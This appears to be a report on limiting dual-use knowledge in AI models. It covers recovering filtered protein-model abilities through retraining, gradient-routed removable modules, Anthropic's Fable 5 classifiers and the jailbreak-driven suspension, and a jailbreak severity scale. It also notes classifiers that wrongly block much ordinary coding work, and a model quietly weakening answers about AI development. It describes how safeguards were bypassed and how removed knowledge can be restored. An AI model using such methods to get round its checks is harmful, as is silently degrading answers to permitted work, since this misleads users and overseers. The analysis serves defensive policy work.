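Larger models cost more to restore. They learned more from each retraining step, but they had more to regain and needed a larger share of their original training to do so. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in text models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, however, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost less than $8,000.

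These prices cover only computing, as does their estimate of about $50 to reverse the filter in Deep Ignorance. Assembling suitable text would cost an attacker far more. But most of the relevant data on viral proteins is already in public databases, sorted and labelled. The labels that make a sequence filter accurate also make the missing data easy to find, so filtering gives protein models little of the resistance it gave text models.

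The remaining barrier is skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that data filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it, and warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models. If so, this barrier depends partly on restrictions on language models.

### What related sequences reveal

Even an attacker without the excluded data might not need it, if a model can infer the excluded family from related sequences. The harmful ability would then be entangled with useful ones, and a developer would have to remove more and more useful data to keep it out.

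The effect of retraining seems to depend heavily on evolutionary distance. Wei and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on data that left out one species but included the rest of its genus, its closest relatives. In both cases, one from the papillomaviruses and one from the herpesviruses, perplexity on the missing species fell to the level of harmless DNA within 50 steps, less than an hour of computing. When they left out a whole genus and kept the rest of its family, transfer was much weaker. After 1,000 steps, perplexity on the missing papillomaviruses had fallen by about 20% but was still above the level of harmless DNA. For the herpesviruses, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

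Maiwald and colleagues found similarly little transfer between virus families. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only some families from the training data mostly worsened predictions for those families, even though many other viruses remained, and left predictions for the other families nearly unchanged. This suggests that how well a model predicts a family's sequences depends largely on that family's own data.

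Models can still learn something about viral proteins from similar proteins in other organisms. Removing those proteins as well as all viruses raised the largest model's error on viral proteins by a further 0.086 nats, about half the increase from removing the viruses alone. The same step made no measurable difference to the model with 8 million parameters. Larger models apparently learn more from distantly related proteins, so a filter that is broad enough for one generation of models may be too narrow for the next. In this study, though, broadening the filter to remove nearly two million non-viral sequences barely changed performance on non-viral proteins.

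The ability to predict the effects of mutations transfers to viruses better than the ability to predict sequences. The model trained without viruses kept 36% of the improvement that the unfiltered model gained with size (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). That range is wide, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. They also found that filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness, such as how well a virus grows, more than predictions of whether a protein stays folded. A plausible explanation is that all proteins obey the same physics of folding, while growth depends on what a particular virus does in its host. In the introduction's additive model, folding belongs mostly to *S*, the shared skill, and growth mostly to *h*, the specialised part.

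Training on harmless data can strengthen the abilities a model uses for both viral and non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest model with the widest filter on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. An unfiltered model given identical training stayed 0.091 ahead on the first set, so the missing viral data still mattered. But a user who retrains a filtered model for ordinary protein engineering may unintentionally restore some of its ability with viruses.

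These measures show how well a model predicts viral proteins, but nobody has established how much a given correlation would help someone cause harm. The experiments also did not test models that look up related sequences while running. Looking up sequences might make filtering less effective, as supplying text did in Deep Ignorance.

Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed a different restriction, controlling access to the most sensitive pathogen data. Maiwald and colleagues see the weak transfer between families as encouraging for this approach. If a model must train on a family's sequences to predict them well, withholding those sequences limits people who retrain models as well as the developers. This could work for data that laboratories have not yet published, but it can do little about viral sequences that anyone can already download.

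## Training removable modules for dual-use knowledge

Filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed set of abilities. To offer vaccine researchers a version with virology knowledge and everyone else a version without it, the developer has to train twice, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gathers the knowledge of each dual-use subject in a separate part of the model that the developer can switch off or delete. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

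### How a module forms

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. The training algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error, and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. What the model learns about viruses therefore ends up spread across the network. Gradient routing adds a switch, *m*, to this step:

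change in weight = −step size × *m* × gradient

Training on the text updates the weight as usual if *m* is 1 and leaves it unchanged if *m* is 0. A developer can influence where in the network the model stores what it learns by setting *m* according to the subject of the text.

GRAM applies this idea in five steps.

1. The developer sorts the training text into general text and labelled dual-use categories, such as virology.
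2. For each category, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons (the simple units that make up a neural network) to every layer. The groups for one category form its module.
3. When the model trains on virology text, it makes predictions with its general weights and the virology module together. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights stay frozen for half or more of these updates.
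4. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn. Now and then the algorithm also switches on a random module, so that the model handles general text well whether or not a module is on.
5. After training, the developer switches each module on or off, or deletes it.

One training run with four modules, each of which can be turned on or off, gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Filtering would need 16 runs, because each configuration corresponds to a different selection of training text. With ten categories, one run would replace 1,024. Few developers would want every combination, and Roland and colleagues mostly compared five configurations, one with no modules on and four with a single module on. They therefore report a fivefold saving.

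### Earlier versions of the idea

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing*. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to a small region of the first eight layers. Deleting the region damaged the whole model, raising its error by 1.69 on virology papers and 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief training on web text to repair the model, and retraining on two virology examples, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The region had therefore held some virology knowledge, but removing it cleanly required the extra training on web text.

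Cloud and colleagues also found that the region had learned more than they had labelled, an effect they call absorption. The remaining error on virology papers was nearly as large when they left the 20 fragments out of the score. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, the model also uses it for related text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

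*Beyond Data Filtering* provided better evidence that deletion removes knowledge rather than suppressing it. The experimenters confined what the model learned from Wikipedia's biology articles to one of 32 attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. After they deleted these parts, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain the level of an unfiltered model. A model trained with a strict filter, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations, needed 13 million. The separation meant that the model needed 5 to 6% more computation to learn everything else equally well.

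### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues first trained a 26-million-parameter model on about 2 million computer-generated children's stories covering 48 topics. They assigned a module to each of four topics, including alien encounters and races against a deadline.

They compared GRAM with five alternatives, three of which appear in the table below. Filtering required training five separate models. A method based on LoRA, a common technique for adapting a finished model with little compute, involved training one model on filtered data and then adding a small set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, involved training a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted stories.

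The scores are compute ratios:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same error ÷ its full training

A ratio of 0.5 on alien stories means a model predicts them only as well as an ordinary model does halfway through training. The last column gives the scores on removed topics after retraining on 128 short passages from each topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
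|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within about 0.02 of filtering in every column. MaxEnt mostly suppressed the topics, and a little retraining brought them back almost completely. Of the four methods in the table, LoRA had the lowest scores on removed topics but was also the weakest on general stories.

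Even a filtered model scored 0.78 on topics it had never trained on, because grammar, common words and the usual shape of a children's story carry over from the other topics. "Removed" here means the model does about as well on a topic as one that never trained on it. Turning a module off changes what the model writes. Roland and colleagues gave it the opening of a story in which Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. Samuel found a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

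Roland and colleagues also used the stories to measure how much isolation harms the model's performance on other material. When they always froze the general weights during training on the four topics, the model scored 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When they never froze them, the scores were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Stricter isolation removed more of the unwanted topic but made the model worse on general stories and kept topics, which is entanglement in the sense of the common-cause argument. For the results in the table, they let the general weights learn from 30% of the batches on the four topics.

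GRAM also worked with as many as 20 topic modules, although scores on removed topics rose modestly as the number of modules grew. Roland and colleagues kept the total amount of text for the modules constant, so with more modules, each had less text to train on.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment used real text and a model with 800 million parameters. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics categories each had about 40 million tokens, mostly from papers. A fourth category contained code in Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Roland and colleagues included ordinary scientific papers in the general data so that a low virology score would reflect missing virology knowledge rather than unfamiliarity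 with the format of a paper.

GRAM and LoRA both scored roughly the same as filtering on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on those that were removed. With its module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology. When Roland and colleagues gradually increased a module's contribution from zero to full strength, the model's score on that subject rose steadily while its general score stayed flat. A developer could therefore grant partial access to a subject.

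They published more exact figures for a smaller model of 200 million parameters, which they trained only once. GRAM scored 0.99 on general text, 1.11 on kept subjects and 0.69 on removed ones. LoRA scored 0.94, 0.90 and 0.61, so it removed more of the targeted knowledge but also preserved less of the rest.

Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover a removed subject by retraining the 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens of text on that subject. GRAM resisted the retraining about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

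The attack was mild, though. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, more than 500 times as many as this attack used. Roland and colleagues say their test represents an attacker with limited means, and that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

GRAM's main practical advantage over filtering is that it needs less computation and storage. The five filtered models together took five times the computation and storage of one ordinary model. GRAM used no more computation than one ordinary training run, and its four modules increased the number of stored weights by about a quarter.

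LoRA offers much the same saving, and developers already know how to use it, but GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once. GRAM's virology score was the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, whereas LoRA's scores fell in every category when all its add-ons were active. The count of 16 usable configurations depends on this result. It is reasonable to infer that the ten configurations with two or three modules also work, but the published comparison covers only one module and all four.

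### Seven model sizes

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. They compared configurations that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. At every size, GRAM's scores on general text and on the removed subjects were close to those from filtering. Scores on the removed subjects fell further below those of an ordinary model of the same size as the models got larger. A likely reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while large ones also learn facts specific to each subject.

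The evidence is weakest for the largest models, which are the most relevant to a frontier developer. Roland and colleagues did only one training run per method at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion. At 5 billion, they also changed how GRAM combined its updates, which made its virology score higher than they had intended.

GRAM and filtering also resisted retraining better as the models grew, partly because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject. That was about 22% of the text on the subject in the smallest model's original training, but about 0.2% in the largest model's. An attacker who wanted to restore a larger model's knowledge would presumably collect more text.

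All these scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In a post about the work, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. A government worried about a weapon would care about absolute capability, which these experiments suggest keeps rising as models get larger.

### Missing labels

The developer has to know which text is dangerous before GRAM can route it. Filtering also requires this, and if a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. GRAM seems to work better than filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues trained models of 400 million parameters after removing the labels from half the data. For unlabelled text, they switched on every GRAM module and updated all the weights. With filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general data.

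With the modules deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute the lower score on the removed subjects to absorption. A virology module that has specialised on labelled papers is already useful for predicting unlabelled ones, so it also learns much of their content.

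They had to make the modules much smaller to get this result, so a developer may need to adjust the design to the quality of the labels. Real labelling errors also tend to follow a pattern. For example, a classifier that recognises virology by its technical terms will keep missing dangerous advice in plain language, and a module trained only on technical papers may not absorb that advice. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

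### Deciding who gets which module

GRAM combines the two positions in the dispute, because training puts the dual-use knowledge in separate modules and the developer decides at deployment who may use them. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could work with the virology module on while everyone else used the same model with it off. No prompt can draw on the contents of a module that is off, because the module takes no part in the model's calculations. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, are one model with different safeguards, so a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 could reach knowledge that is still active in the model.

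Vetting would still be a weak point. In the introduction's formula, giving verified users access is worth *av* − *ed*, where *e* is the share of malicious users who get in. GRAM could lower *e*, because an attacker would have to pass the vetting instead of just rephrasing a request. But with the introduction's invented values for an extreme harm (*v* = 100, *a* = 0.9 and *d* = 10,000), access is worthwhile only if *e* stays below 0.9%. If the developer can't keep *e* that low, it should delete the module from every copy.

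The switch also works only while the developer controls the weights, because anyone who stole a copy with all four modules could turn them on. Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules, and the published model should then resist retraining about as well as a filtered one. In a July post quoted in a press release (AE Studio, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

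### What stays in the general weights

The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while nearly all the code in the training data was in the general category. If the common-cause argument is right, skill at exploiting flaws comes largely from understanding code, and deleting the module would leave most of that skill in place. This concern is realistic because Claude Opus 5 is much better than its predecessor at writing exploits, even though Anthropic says it avoided training the model on cyber tasks.

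The category may also match the danger poorly. Roland and colleagues illustrate the module's contents with a sentence about attacks that make another AI model misclassify its inputs. These attacks are a standard topic in security research, but they have little to do with breaking into a company's network.

In the introduction's additive model, GRAM removes the specialised part *h* but leaves the general skill *S*. A developer could try to remove *S* too by routing ordinary code into the module, but the public version would program poorly. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could reduce this harm. Roland and colleagues also say that when abilities overlap heavily, a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

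The experiments cannot show how heavily the abilities overlap, because they measure how well a model predicts text rather than what it can do. The compute ratio can also make a small difference look large, since a model's error falls more slowly as training continues. In a hypothetical case where error is proportional to the amount of training raised to the power −0.1, a model with a ratio of 0.7 would have an error only about 4% higher than the ordinary model's. A small average increase could still hide an important loss. In a few example sentences, the added error fell mainly on specialist words such as "fission" and barely affected the rest. Nobody has tested whether a model without the virology module gives a novice less help in a laboratory.

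Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview includes no comparison of how well models with and without security training exploit and patch vulnerabilities. GRAM could allow that comparison with much less training, because a single run supplies both models, one with the cybersecurity module on and one with it off. The model would have to be capable enough to write exploits, which probably rules out the models that Roland and colleagues trained.

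A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge or read it in the prompt, as a reader of Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post pointed out. A commenter replied that the developer of a closed model could monitor prompts for dangerous material, and that making an attacker supply millions of tokens of virology is better than having the model know it already. This reply is convincing for a model on the developer's own servers, but nobody would be monitoring the prompts if the model ran on an attacker's computer.

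It is also unclear whether the modules would stay separate in a commercial product. Companies put their models through post-training, which Roland and colleagues say could either reinforce or erode the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) has since used gradient routing in reinforcement learning, but to isolate unwanted behaviour rather than dual-use knowledge.

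Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will. No developer appears to have announced using GRAM in production since then. Roland and colleagues expect that doing so would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid.

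## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model released with two levels of safeguards

GRAM would let a developer switch off dual-use knowledge inside a model. Anthropic took a simpler approach with the model it released on 9 June 2026, which keeps all its knowledge regardless of who uses it. The public can buy it as Claude Fable 5, which has strict safety classifiers. Vetted partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing, get it as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer classifiers. Anthropic confirms that both have the same weights.

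Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld the similar Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager who called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative", meaning they would also catch some legitimate work. According to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions where no classifier triggers.

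### How a request passes through the safeguards

Suppose a Fable 5 user asks for a working exploit for a flaw in a web browser. While the model processes the request, a probe checks its activations for signs of harmful cyber work. The probe screens all traffic, which probably takes little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. It passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

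Anthropic's own apps then pass the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Software developers who connect their products directly to Fable 5 get a refusal with a stated reason by default, but they can choose to have refused requests sent automatically to another model. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also decline to write the exploit.

Fallback limits what a user can gain from Fable 5. If every cyber request ends up with Opus 4.8, the user has roughly that model's cyber ability, which anyone could already buy. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and it published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only after an average of 27 turns. A user would presumably have received some of the model's work before the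 block.

Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) and the development of frontier language models. At first, the model gave worse answers to requests in the last group without telling the user. After a backlash, Anthropic switched to a fallback that it discloses to users the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A hidden restriction gives an attacker less to learn from, but honest users can't tell a poor answer from a deliberately weakened one.

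### Four categories of cyber use

After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
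| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic concedes that all security abilities are dual-use, including those it prohibits. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection to check whether their own alarms work. Anthropic prohibits requests for the abilities it does because they help attackers far more than they help defenders, or because the possible harm is so great.

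Anthropic writes that in high-risk dual use, the context of who is doing the work and who authorised it distinguishes legitimate cases from harmful ones. This is the fourth premise of the common-cause argument. A classifier with access only to the conversation can't verify authorisation, so Fable 5 refuses both professionals and criminals. Mythos 5 is available to professionals whom Anthropic has checked in advance.

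Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if widely available models from other companies can't easily find it, and as low-risk once they can. This rule makes sense as policy, but it must be hard to apply to a single request. Someone who asks for a scan of a large program doesn't know what flaws are in it, and the request looks the same whether the scan will find a beginner's mistake or something only a top expert would notice.

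### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer of probably harmless requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100,000 requests a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks those above a cut-off. Of these requests, 1,000 are attacks and 99,000 are harmless. Lowering the cut-off widens the safety margin and can block more attacks, but it can also block more harmless requests.

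| Cut-off | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 (10%) | 990 (1%) |
| 50 | 30 (3%) | 4,950 (5%) |
| 30 | 10 (1%) | 14,850 (15%) |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 stops 70 more attacks and blocks 3,960 more harmless requests, or about 57 for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it again to 30 stops only 20 more attacks and blocks another 9,900 harmless requests, or 495 for each. The second step is worthwhile only if one attack does more harm than 495 wrongful blocks. Fallback makes that step easier to justify, because a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

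A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If rewording an attack lowers its score from 80 to 55, the attack gets past a cut-off of 70 but not one of 50. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests inside the margin. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class of them.

Before the release, Anthropic used an automated attacker to test the safeguards on short offensive tasks. The attacker could start again after a block or split a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%.

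Human experts made more progress. Within a few hours, AISI found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The results probably differ because AISI developed its own method, as a determined attacker would.

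Anthropic also ran a public competition to jailbreak Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. About 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task, but no universal jailbreak. Competitors could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model or rewind a conversation after a block. Real attackers would have had more freedom, so the results probably overstate how hard the safeguards are to break. Anthropic expected them to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and wrote that perfect resistance is probably impossible.

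### The suspension

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, tested Fable 5 just after its release on 9 June. They found a way to prompt it that got past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to the Mythos models.

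Accounts of the next day conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. Reuters reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

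That afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

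The directive in effect created an access tier based on nationality. A developer can enforce a tier only if it can check who qualifies, and Anthropic's public service had no nationality check. Vetted partners were a problem too, because Anthropic had approved them as organisations and many of them employ foreign nationals.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Officials could judge those users individually, which is impossible for a product open to the public. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier.

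### What the bypass unlocked

Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the flaws as minor and previously known, and objected that other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic said later tests supported that objection. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by tricking Fable 5 into giving these particular answers.

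In a letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the threat.

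Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. A bypass that works for an easy flaw might also work for a hard one, where Fable 5 would be far ahead of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic answers that the technique elicited only behaviour inside the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to the Mythos models. That would resolve this concern if Anthropic had tried the technique on harder targets, but it does not mention doing so.

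The suspension is also a poor measure of how well the classifiers worked, because officials had other reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. S&P Global reports that when a member of Congress later asked about Jassy's call, Commerce Department official Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call.

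During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts say no known technique can provide this. Anthropic argued that making it an industry standard to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases. This objection is fair, but it also supports the case for restrictions in training, because if every classifier has some bypass, a developer who leaves a dangerous ability in the weights has to accept that someone will occasionally reach it.

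The episode also showed that a developer can change deployment controls quickly. Anthropic took the model offline within hours and added a classifier for the reported technique less than three weeks later, without changing the model's weights.

### The cost to legitimate users

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it does not show how well the safeguards would resist a new one. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

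In exchange, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. At launch, the company had said that any safeguard activated in less than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That average covers all users, so it understates how often safeguards activate for programmers, because people who want help with an essay or a spreadsheet rarely raise the restricted subjects.

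Judging by the software-engineering test Frontier-Bench, programmers had a very different experience. According to thezvi, safety classifiers triggered at a rate of 42% for Fable 5 and 5% for Claude Opus 5, and never triggered for OpenAI's competing model Sol. Because the test is meant to measure engineering skill, most of Fable 5's interruptions were probably false alarms.

Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The fall from 42% to 5% on the benchmark is an 88% reduction, close to the company's estimate. If Fable 5's classifiers interrupted 5% of all sessions, an 85% reduction would leave 0.75%.

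The reduction could come from more accurate classifiers or from a decision to allow more, and Anthropic's figure does not separate the two. Anthropic did allow more, whether or not accuracy also improved. Opus 5's classifiers permit searches for flaws in source code, but still block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. As thezvi points out, the block on searching compiled programs favours companies that release only those, since outsiders can't use Opus 5 to search them. It also inconveniences defenders who have to check software they bought without source code. Enterprises and researchers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can use a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions.

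thezvi also asks why Anthropic could not apply the improvement to Fable 5, given that Opus 5's safeguards seemed to resist attack about as well. One reason may be that a missed attack on Fable 5 would do more harm, because the underlying model is better at exploitation. In the invented example, a cut-off of 30 might suit Fable 5 and a cut-off of 50 might suit Opus 5, even with identical classifiers. If leaving cyber tasks out of training did hold back Opus 5's exploitation skill, it also spared ordinary programmers many interruptions. A partial restriction in training can be useful in this way without removing the ability, because it lets the developer relax the controls at deployment.

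Anthropic has since narrowed Fable 5's margin in another field, biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the classifier now triggers on many fewer benign requests than it did at launch.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version in July. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four criteria.

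| Criterion | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools they already have? | Output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | For how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One technique that works for many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | Success on the first or second try, with little skill at prompting |
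| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | The technique is already public |

The total score sets a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

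Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same discovery today would give an attacker zero gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Measuring uplift this way fits the purpose of a block, which is to protect people from attackers. Every block denies legitimate users some help, and it protects nobody if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. Blocking a flaw-finding tool that gives attackers nothing new would do harm, because defenders could have used it to find and fix the flaw. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's bypass would presumably have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0.

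Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale with this result, and the choice of baseline has a drawback. As ordinary models improve, a jailbreak that unlocks a given attack will score lower, even if the vulnerable systems remain unpatched and more people can attack them. If one company releases a strong model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks on everyone else's models also score lower. The scale can therefore show whether a particular jailbreak increased the danger, but a government also has to consider the total danger from all the available tools.

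The scale would not have settled the June dispute without tests that both sides trusted. CAISI could run those tests independently. Anthropic argued on 12 June that other models could find the same flaws, but officials went ahead with the directive anyway. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

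## OpenAI's access tiers for cybersecurity work

Fable 5's classifiers refuse penetration testers as well as criminals because the two can type the same request. In his 2025 paper on access controls, Wybitul attributes this to a lack of information about who is asking and why, which stronger jailbreak resistance does not fix. He therefore wants developers to check facts about the user that are hard to fake, such as identity, employer or a government certificate. OpenAI has built its cybersecurity programme around such checks.

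### How access control would work

Wybitul objects that unlearning ignores context and that refusal training relies on context users can invent. A developer could in theory train a model to rely on verified facts instead. Wybitul expects this to be harder to inspect and change than a separate system around the model, so he proposes a separate system.

1. Experts divide a sensitive field into content categories. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and operating special equipment. The experts rate each part by how often it serves harmless or harmful ends.
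2. The developer chooses a check for each category. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology needs none, instructions for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category.
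5. If not, it refuses and names the check that would unlock the answer. When the category is uncertain, it can answer but keep fuller logs, or hold the answer for review.

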